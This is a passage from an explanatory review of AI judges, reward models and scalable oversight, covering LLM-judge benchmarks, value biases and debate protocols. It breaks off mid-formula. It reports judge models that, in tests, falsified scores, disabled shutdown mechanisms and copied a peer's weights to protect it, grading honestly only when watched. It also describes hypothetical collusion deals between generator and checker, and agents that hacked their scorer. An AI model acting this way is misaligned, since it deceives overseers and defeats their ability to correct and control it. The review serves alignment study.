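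Most of the worse attempts were real mistakes by various models. The team made others by changing a little of the agent's text in good attempts, so that a judge couldn't reject them for their length or style. The table shows some of the 21 judges they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Average over seven groups of tasks | Hard planning over several turns | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
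| Qwen-Plus | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Inf-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters | 69% | 65% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters | 67% | 60% | 57% |
| QRM-Gemma, a reward model with 27 billion parameters | 53% | 49% | 55% |

No judge averaged more than 70%, and no judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was the best at recognising a proper refusal but did no better than guessing on the hardest planning tasks. Size was also a poor guide to performance. A judge with 4 billion parameters came within three points of the best, while a reward model nearly seven times larger barely beat guessing.

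Differences of a few points in the individual groups mean little. The hard planning group has only 73 pairs, so chance alone could easily move a score by six points, and the refusal group has only 51. Another limitation is that a panel of language models chose the answers counted as correct. Two people checked a sample, and their agreement on planning had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which means they agreed on roughly 85% of pairs if both choices were equally common. That suggests the questions have fairly clear answers, but it doesn't directly show how often the panel chose them.

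Judges' accuracy was fairly steady for records up to about 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell most for judges that read both attempts together, probably because they had twice as much to read. The size of the fall is uncertain because few pairs in the test are that long, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate test, Long-RewardBench, on which many reward models also got substantially worse as their inputs grew. Another test, AgentRewardBench, measures whether automatic judges can reliably assess agents that use websites.

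Some of the mistakes came on tasks much like those of a plan judge. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan, so they were judging against the wrong goal. In long conversations, judges often overlooked a harmful final step if many helpful ones had come before it. They also gave credit for retrying a failed action in exactly the same way, which shows effort but can't be expected to work.

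These judgements were the easier kind, because the records include what happened. The judge could read the error messages and see what each tool returned, and ordinary reward models did as well as the best language models on recovery from errors, where that evidence is plainest. A judge assessing a plan before the agent acts would have none of this evidence. Wang and colleagues also doubt that such judges would give reliable scores in training, where they often have to rate a single attempt with nothing to compare it to. Many of the judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, and a generator trained against such a judge could raise its score by calling tools it doesn't need.

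## Must a judge that can check plans itself be aligned?

Some writers on AI risk think that a judge able to check a planner's work would need to be aligned as much as the planner does. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. To rank plans, a judge needs a way to predict their consequences and a standard for deciding which consequences are better.
2. A learned judge gets both from training, and training can get either one wrong.
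3. A developer who picks plans by the judge's scores, or trains a generator on them, is acting on the judge's standard.
4. If that standard is wrong, the plans will be bad, however faithfully the generator does what the judge rewards.
5. So the developer can't align the generator without first aligning the judge.

The Midas and Madrid examples make it hard to deny that a judge of real plans needs both predictions and a standard, but one model doesn't have to supply both. A developer can take the predictions from a separate forecaster and write part of the standard as rules. The rest of the argument is weaker, and "aligning the judge" covers several different requirements.

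### Where a judge's standard comes from

Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a system's predictions much more reliably than its standard for judging outcomes. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which help correct it. But a wrong standard may agree with the right one on every training example, so training wouldn't correct it. For example, if a judge of building plans thinks a weak beam will hold, the beam breaks and reveals the mistake. But if the judge ignores the loss of daylight in neighbouring houses, the finished building can match all the judge's predictions, and only a complaint from the neighbours would reveal the fault.

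Developers collect human ratings partly to hear such complaints. Yudkowsky answers that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. The optimists described earlier would reply that a language model has absorbed a great deal about human values from ordinary text before it sees any ratings. That seems right, but the model can also pick up leanings from that text that its developers didn't choose.

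In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best things and half about the worst, and recorded the reward for every possible one-token answer. Using a list compiled by psychologists, they then compared words about individual achievement ("agency" words, such as "success" and "skills") with words about relationships ("communion" words, such as "love" and "friends").

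On questions about the best things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst things, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation). Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers, with averages of five and zero for Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

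The researchers traced the difference back to the language models. For each word, let p be the probability that a Gemma model gives it as the answer and q the probability that a Llama model does. Their measure is

score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p).

A word with a 10% probability under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores about 0.35. A word that is a hundred times likelier under Llama, but has only a 0.01% probability there, scores about 0.0002, so words that are very unlikely under both models hardly count. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had nearly the lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. A developer therefore can't expect a larger judge to be free of this leaning.

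Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes this gap by training their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 preferences, and both still differed from a reward model based on Qwen, a third family. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

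This supports the premise that training can give a judge a standard nobody intended. People who choose a base model for its performance are also choosing some of its values. But most of the answers were one word long, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" as a quiz answer is little evidence of how a judge would rank two business plans. Nothing in the experiment suggests that these reward models try to make the world freer or more loving, though a generator trained on their scores would still drift toward the answers they favor.

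### An agent that aims for a good grade

How much harm a wrong standard causes depends on how hard something searches for plans that satisfy it. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) makes the best-known case that such a search defeats any judge. Alex Turner, who published it as TurnTrout, also objected to davidad's scorer.

Turner imagines an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The developers want diamonds, so they train the grader to estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce. They also succeed in giving the actor a single aim, to find the plan with the highest grade. Turner argues that this is the problem, because the actor is now aiming at high grades instead of diamonds. A plan that causes the grader to make an enormous, mistaken estimate serves that aim better than one that produces a large number of real diamonds.

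The actor doesn't need to tamper with anything for this to happen. If the grade were how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for plans that would fool him.

Turner thinks it is misleading to call the grade a slightly inaccurate stand-in for diamonds. He expects that two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He doesn't expect this of an AI that is fanatical about high estimates of diamonds. He also imagines two schoolchildren, one whose mother makes him care about working hard and one whose mother makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. The second child has a reason to study his mother and find out what fools her.

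He thought a more capable grader wouldn't be enough. He was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't succeed even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He also advised against adding more graders. He thought the design itself was unwise because one part of the system works to find errors while another works to prevent them.

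Turner allowed some exceptions. If the actor has only a few possible actions, the grader has few opportunities to go wrong, but this protection disappears quickly as the choices multiply. Three paragraphs of English might contain 400 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^1,880 sequences of that length. A grader that gives 1 to a single plan written by the developers and 0 to everything else can't be fooled either, but the developers already had that plan. Turner's claim is about plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the plans they would want a powerful planner to find.

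Turner's argument is about what an agent aims for once it is trained. He explicitly excludes the ordinary use of a grader to reward an agent during training, since an agent rewarded for touching diamonds may come to aim for diamonds rather than rewards. One commenter gave the example of a simulated robot trained on human judgements to do a backflip. It presumably learned to do the backflip, not to track what the judges thought of it. The argument therefore applies to a learned evaluator if a planner searches directly for high scores when deciding what to do, or if training happens to produce a generator that aims for high scores. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their scorer worked, may be an early example of such a generator.

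Turner's main critic in the comments agreed that such an actor would exploit the grader's errors, but asked what the alternative was. The mother who wants a hard-working son still has to instil that value in him, and she might instead get a boy who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who means to reward an agent for making diamonds might mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds, or instil a liking for pretty, transparent rocks and end up with a universe full of quartz. The critic thought wrong values and an exploitable grader were two forms of the same problem.

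Turner answered that values don't have to be exact. People can truly love their mothers without all loving in precisely the same way, and they don't search for loopholes in that love. But a grader that badly overrates even one of an astronomical number of plans will almost always ruin the result, because the actor is looking for that plan. The critic replied that the grader only has to be robust enough to keep this particular actor from exploiting its errors, and that an agent with the wrong values will pursue those values just as hard.

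They also disagreed about which plans an agent would think of. Turner expects an agent rewarded in training for high grades to know a lot about its grader, so it would readily think of plans such as studying the grader's code, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds would have learned about diamonds instead. The critic saw this as a question of degree, namely how bad the grader would be at noticing that a plan was going to trick it. At one point Turner guessed that they both thought an agent aimed at grades was harder to get good results from, and that they mainly disagreed about whether values are easier to instil than the aim of getting good grades.

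The critic also thought graders had an advantage because they let developers leave questions open. If people don't yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give its best score to a plan that helps them decide. Another participant pointed out that this works only if the grader scores that plan above every plan that tricks it. A further objection was that an agent with its own values decides what counts as a trick. What its programmers would call an exploit may look to the agent like a clever idea, and no one outside the agent is grading it.

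Some commenters asked how people manage, since people also judge their own plans and can fool themselves. People who know that propaganda can deceive them have a reason not to look for the argument that would persuade them most. A judge that accounted for its own errors could apply the same reasoning. It should give a low score to the plan "generate millions of plans and carry out the one I rate highest".

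A developer who selects plans by a judge's scores unavoidably acts on the judge's standard. The best answer to this concern is that a wrong standard, like any other error in an evaluator, does less damage when the developer only chooses among a few ordinary plans.

### Predicting, reporting and wanting

Requiring the judge to be aligned could mean requiring it to predict accurately, to report honestly, or to have good aims of its own. A building inspector has to know whether a beam will hold and report what she finds, but she doesn't have to want the building to go up. Her aims start to matter if she owns the site next door, because she then has a reason to falsify her report.

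A judge can apply a standard without adopting it as an aim, by treating it as something to predict. A lawyer can predict how a jury will vote without sharing the jurors' opinions. Similarly, a judge can predict how its users would rate an outcome if they understood it, and need not care whether the outcome occurs. If the predictions are good and the judge reports them honestly, its verdicts follow the intended standard even where nobody can check them. Such a judge is aligned in the sense that matters for supervision, even if it doesn't have good aims.

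On this reading, moving the problem to the judge makes it smaller, because the judge doesn't have to act in the world or want what people want. The problem is still large, because nobody has an answer key for the plans that matter most, and developers can't look up what users would say about a plan "if they understood it." A judge trained on what users actually say may learn to predict approval that users give because a plan misled them.

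This distinction helps with interpreting experiments. The biases that Christian and colleagues found are errors in the standard a judge applies, so they make the judge less accurate but not dishonest. To find dishonesty, researchers have to catch a judge giving a verdict that it has reason to think is false.

### Judges that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would protect other models from being shut down. In one test, described in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a judge model scored the work of a second model, its peer, and wrote an evaluation report. Under a company policy document, any agent scoring below a threshold would be shut down. The team set the threshold at 80 for a set of factual tasks and tried both 80 and 90 on two other sets. The peer's true performance was always below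 the threshold, so an honest report would get it shut down.

Nobody told the judge to protect the peer, and the models knew only about past interactions with it. Yet all eight models in the study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected peers in some way. Across the tests, models deliberately put errors in their responses, disabled shutdown mechanisms, and copied a peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. They did this more for peers that had been cooperative, but also for some they recognised as uncooperative.

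Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that judges in some cases appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were monitoring them, and to fudge the scores or secretly save the peer's weights when they thought people weren't. A judge that can give the accurate score when monitored did not inflate it elsewhere out of ignorance. Better predictions would therefore not fix this judge, and a test on a fixed set of answers might not reveal the fault.

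These experiments are weaker evidence about the models' goals. A model may be continuing a familiar kind of story about loyal machines, learned from fiction. The setting was also artificial, since few judges receive a document stating that a low score will destroy a peer model. The study's highest figure, 99%, is a rate of protecting cooperative peers and doesn't measure how far judges inflated their scores. Developers could hide the consequences of a score from the judge, but a judge capable of checking plans might work them out.

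A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, again found that a peer's quality made a difference. It also describes models that openly refused the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes objected that shutting the peer down would be unethical, or treated the peer as a sentient being. Open refusal can also interfere with human oversight, but a developer can see it and use a different judge, whereas a falsely high score gives the developer no such warning.

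### Bargains between generator and judge

The models in these tests protected their peers without getting anything in return. Yudkowsky argues that much more advanced systems could strike deals with each other, so that developers would gain nothing by setting one against another. In his example, a system that designs tiny machines has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, and the system that checks its designs has a hidden goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it.

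In a simpler version that needs no commitment, the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the design, built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker can see this, but people can't. Yudkowsky says human-level systems couldn't verify such commitments, so his argument is about systems well beyond that level. It is unknown whether any system will be able to read another's intentions from its code, and today's developers can't do it for the models they have trained themselves.

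The deal also depends on the checker wanting something that the designer can provide later. Developers can try to prevent this by rewarding the judge for every real fault it finds, as Wu and colleagues rewarded their critic. This helps if the judge comes to aim at finding faults. But Yudkowsky's example assumes systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Such a judge might find faults reliably throughout training and still accept a large enough offer afterwards.

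A judge with no aims about the future would have nothing to gain from any offer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but pursue no goals. One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

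Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He disagrees with the pessimists about whether something that capable must also have aims. His proposal assumes that a system can predict accurately and report honestly without having aims.

Several difficulties remain even if it is possible:

- **People still have to define harm.** Even a perfect model of the world doesn't supply that standard.
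- **Small risks add up.** Suppose the guardrail blocks actions with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that each fall just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of serious harm is about 10% every day.
- **The agent's search can find the guardrail's mistakes.** A guardrail is as exposed to this as any other learned evaluator.
- **A good predictor is easy to misuse.** Somebody can ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and repeat. The combination is an agent, even if the predictor alone is not.

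The first of these is the original worry about the judge's standard. Removing the judge's aims does not address it, though it does remove one reason for the judge to lie. Nobody has yet shown at the scale of current frontier models that training can produce such a predictor and that it stays free of aims as it becomes more capable.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A judge can favour a generator because it shares the generator's errors, even if it has no goals and isn't colluding with the generator. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly shared errors affect verdicts.

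They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise merely because two models are both good. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 64% of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they will agree about 65% of the time by chance. The measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

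If these two models actually agreed on 80% of questions, their similarity would be about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0 and identical models score 1. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives every option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

The team used nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Every model answered each question twice, once by picking an option and once in its own words. The team calculated true accuracy and the similarities from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

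All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

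A judge that shares a generator's false belief will honestly mark the false answer right, so this result isn't evidence of loyalty. Some real favouritism could still contribute, such as a liking for a familiar style. Goel and colleagues also point out that they found a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

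Using another company's model as the judge may help less than expected, because it may make mistakes similar to the generator's. One study compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study predates current models, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

Shared mistakes also weaken panels of judges, even honest ones, just as they weaken repeated checks by one model. Suppose five judges each miss 20% of bad plans and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses about 6%. If they all miss the same plans, the panel misses 20%, and their unanimity makes the wrong verdict look more trustworthy.

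### One overseer training the next

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, resembles the chain of simulated experts described earlier, in which each system judged a slightly more capable successor. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they can do more than the person or one assistant could alone. Developers train a new assistant to match what this team would do or approve of. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats. In every round, the team should be somewhat more capable than the system it oversees. If the first overseer has good aims and every round preserves them, the last system should have them too.

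The outcome depends on whether overseers correct the faults they inherit. If every round introduces new faults into 1% of a system's judgements and no overseer corrects inherited faults, about 18% of judgements will be faulty after 20 rounds, and about 63% after 100. If each overseer instead removes a fifth of the faults it inherits, the share never rises much above 5%. Pessimists expect faults to build up, while optimists expect overseers to catch them. An overseer can only remove faults it recognises, and recognising a fault is hardest when the overseer shares it or the system being trained is hiding it.

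Some evidence shows that a successor doesn't have to inherit its supervisor's errors. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues used language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label training examples for models with 7 to 9 billion. Across 15 language tasks, the larger models initially averaged 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the larger models averaged 82.5%. They gained most on tasks where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes. The experiment measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether good aims or honesty would also pass from supervisor to successor.

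Turner rejects amplification if the trained system's ultimate aim is to win the overseer's approval, since that system would look for the overseer's errors. His critic thinks amplification is more likely to produce systems with goals of their own, and that better oversight would help developers notice when those goals are slightly wrong. Turner agrees that the systems would probably have goals of their own. So his objection is no reason to avoid training with an overseer, though the overseer still has to reward the right things.

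According to a philosophical argument from 2026, a judge that evaluates alignment has two tasks. It must test whether a model's behaviour breaks a stated principle, and it must decide what should count as misalignment. Developers can automate the testing fairly easily because they have a standard to compare the results with. They have no independent standard for deciding what misalignment is, and general principles never settle every case. To verify that the judge is aligned before handing over this work, a developer would already need to know what an aligned model looks like. On this argument, verification therefore can't be the basis for automating the evaluation of alignment.

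Its proposed foundation is trust, similar to the trust that lets scientists rely on results they don't have time to reproduce. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen doubts that people can trust machines in this sense, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The 2026 argument addresses this objection by proposing three conditions that could take the place of accountability. The judge must be able to handle cases that the principles leave open, do so predictably, and let people find and correct its mistakes.

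Someone still has to verify that a judge meets those conditions. This may be easier than the original verification problem, since a developer can test whether a judge accepts correction without knowing the right answer to every ethical question. But the tests work only if the judge behaves the same way outside them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments and declined to make a formal assessment.

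## Can a weaker evaluator be helped to judge a stronger generator?

A developer who can't establish that a powerful judge is aligned can instead use a weaker judge that is easier to trust, such as a person or a small model, and give it help from other models. Those models may be as strong as the generator, and the developer doesn't have to trust them if the judge can check what they offer. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. The methods differ in what they rely on the weak judge to do reliably.

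### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest help is a list of possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the text describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by identifying him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game.

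People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found planted flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Stronger models' summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing wrong with more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Larger models were still better at criticising their own summaries, because their ability to find flaws improved faster than the flaws became harder to find.

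A critic can only pass on what it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model by the quality of the answers each one leads to:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model chooses by its own estimate of whether each is flawed.
- **Critique (C):** the quality of the better of two answers, when the choice depends on how serious a flaw the model can point out to a person.

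If D is higher than C, the model's critiques leave out some of its information about which answers are bad. The team found such a gap for summaries, and it did not shrink as the models grew. The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better than the model's own estimates on addition and a reading test. Some of the gap may be harmless, because a model could learn to recognise a careless labeller's writing style without being able to identify what is wrong with a summary. But if a model rates a plan as bad and can't explain why, its rating doesn't help a judge evaluate the plan.

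Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. To create faults with known answers, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, much as with InstructGPT. CriticGPT's training therefore also relied on a learned evaluator, although that evaluator's labels came from people who knew where the bug was.

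CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than paid reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, though they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT mistakes, contractors preferred the model-written critique to the human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there, and longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

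All of this requires the judge to tell a real flaw from an invented one once someone has pointed it out. Wentworth's critic thought this was usually easy. Saunders and colleagues were less sure, and warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model judge a stronger model's solutions. The strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, for which the true results were known. The researchers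 scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Tasks | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
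| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, within chance |

Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones hardly changed. Reducing wrongful approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the generator to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

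Elasky and colleagues attribute the split in the table to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. Those judges checked solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and summarised that opinion as if it were testimony. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

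The judge didn't have to be good at solving the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it still gained 14 points as a judge. Further rounds in which the two strong models answered each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with fewer model calls.

### Why two debaters can do more than one adviser

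Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a judge chooses the winner. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their main theoretical result, which is that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, even though the judge runs only in polynomial time. With a single adviser who provides one short piece of evidence, such a judge can settle only questions in NP.

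Debate can help a judge check more by narrowing a dispute to something small. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a program prints "yes" after running for 1,048,576 steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If her claim about the result is false, then either the memory isn't in that state halfway through or that state doesn't lead to "yes". The other debater, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice must then write down the memory at the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one step remains, and the judge checks it.

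If Alice is right, she can answer truthfully every time, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob chooses. If she is wrong, Bob can always choose a half that contains a mistake. A program with a polynomial amount of memory may run for exponentially many steps, but the contents of its memory are short enough to write down and the number of rounds is only polynomial, so the same method covers all of PSPACE.

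*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a judge's work as the number of bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that a small number is enough even for complex tasks.

The theorem applies only if the judge correctly answers the one small question that remains at the end. The debaters also have to be real opponents, which rules out bargains like the one between Yudkowsky's designer and checker. Optimal play may also take an enormous amount of computation, because Bob has to know what the program does at every step. According to Elasky and colleagues, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced this last requirement by designing debates in which an honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

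### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater may know that an opponent's claim is false without knowing which part of the argument for it is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls an argument obfuscated when one of its parts is false but neither debater could find that part in a reasonable time.

In the standard example, Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob can quickly find out that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't reveal a factor, but he would have to factor the number to know which claim is false. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten again. Getting down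 to a single candidate takes about 1,000 rounds, so the chance that Bob guesses correctly every time is about 1 in 10^1000. Alice almost always wins, and she doesn't need to know the factor either.

Here, Bob could show the judge the fast test instead. But the example stands for arguments with no such shortcut, such as a long argument that a design is safe, where one of thousands of steps is wrong.

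Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by changing Bob's job. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the question into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each part and no longer has to pick out the false one. In the example, he can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. To win, Alice would have to show that one of those estimates is wrong, which she can't do because she doesn't know where the factor is. Her argument needs all ten claims to be true, and ten claims at 90% each give it little support (0.9^10 is about 35% if they are independent), so she no longer gains from a flaw that nobody can find.

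This also makes it harder for an honest prover to win. If the number is prime and a dishonest Bob still gives each range 90%, Alice has to show that 90% is too low, which may take just as much computation. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates of their parts. A conclusion that needs only seven of ten independent pieces of evidence is fairly stable, while one that depends on every step in a chain of ten is not. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with a stable argument using about as much computation as a dishonest opponent. The paper also warns that honest debaters can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

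Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a protocol for questions with stable arguments. They prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, consulting it without analysing it, can do better on these questions. Their result concerns how to run the debate, so a developer can't use it to determine whether there is a stable argument for the safety of a particular plan.

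### Debates with real judges

Many of the early positive results for debate came from experiments where the debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the story too, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues gave neither side hidden information in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

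After a debate, the share of human judges who chose the right claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Advice from a single model, which argued for the right claim in some sessions and the wrong one in others, made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). After a debate about one claim, accuracy on a related question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

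Language models benefited less consistently from the same kind of debate. As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining models' verdicts helped significantly. When panels of similar models discussed a case, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. When the models on the panel differed, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

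A debate is useful only if true claims are easier to defend to the particular judge than false ones. This seems to have been weakly true for these people and for some of the models. When it isn't true, training the debaters makes matters worse, because they learn to say whatever persuades the judge.

A weak judge may also find it hard to follow a debate between two skilled opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative in which the two advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step and reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The method also removes the protection that opposition was supposed to provide, because advisers who share a mistake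 will agree on it.

Debate was originally meant to supply a reward for training, but researchers have only recently tested it in that role. Carro and colleagues report that in one 2026 study, training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge rules without seeing either model's private reasoning. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces exploitation of the reward compared with standard training on AI feedback.

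### Combining many weak verifiers

A developer without a good verifier may still have dozens of mediocre ones, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents Weaver, a method for combining them. Unlike Song's team, the paper defines the gap as a loss: the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is right, minus the share for which the system picks a right one. If the samples include a right answer for 90% of questions and the verifiers pick a right one for 75%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

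Weaver combines scores from 33 reward models and LLM judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to verify answers. The best verifiers picked right answers up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst, so a plain average of their scores gave too much influence to bad ones. Weighting them by accuracy did up to 11.2 points better, but measuring their accuracy directly takes many labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates it from how often the verifiers agree.

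A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that judges A, B and C are right with probabilities a, b and c, whether the answer is good or bad, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement between A and B = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b),

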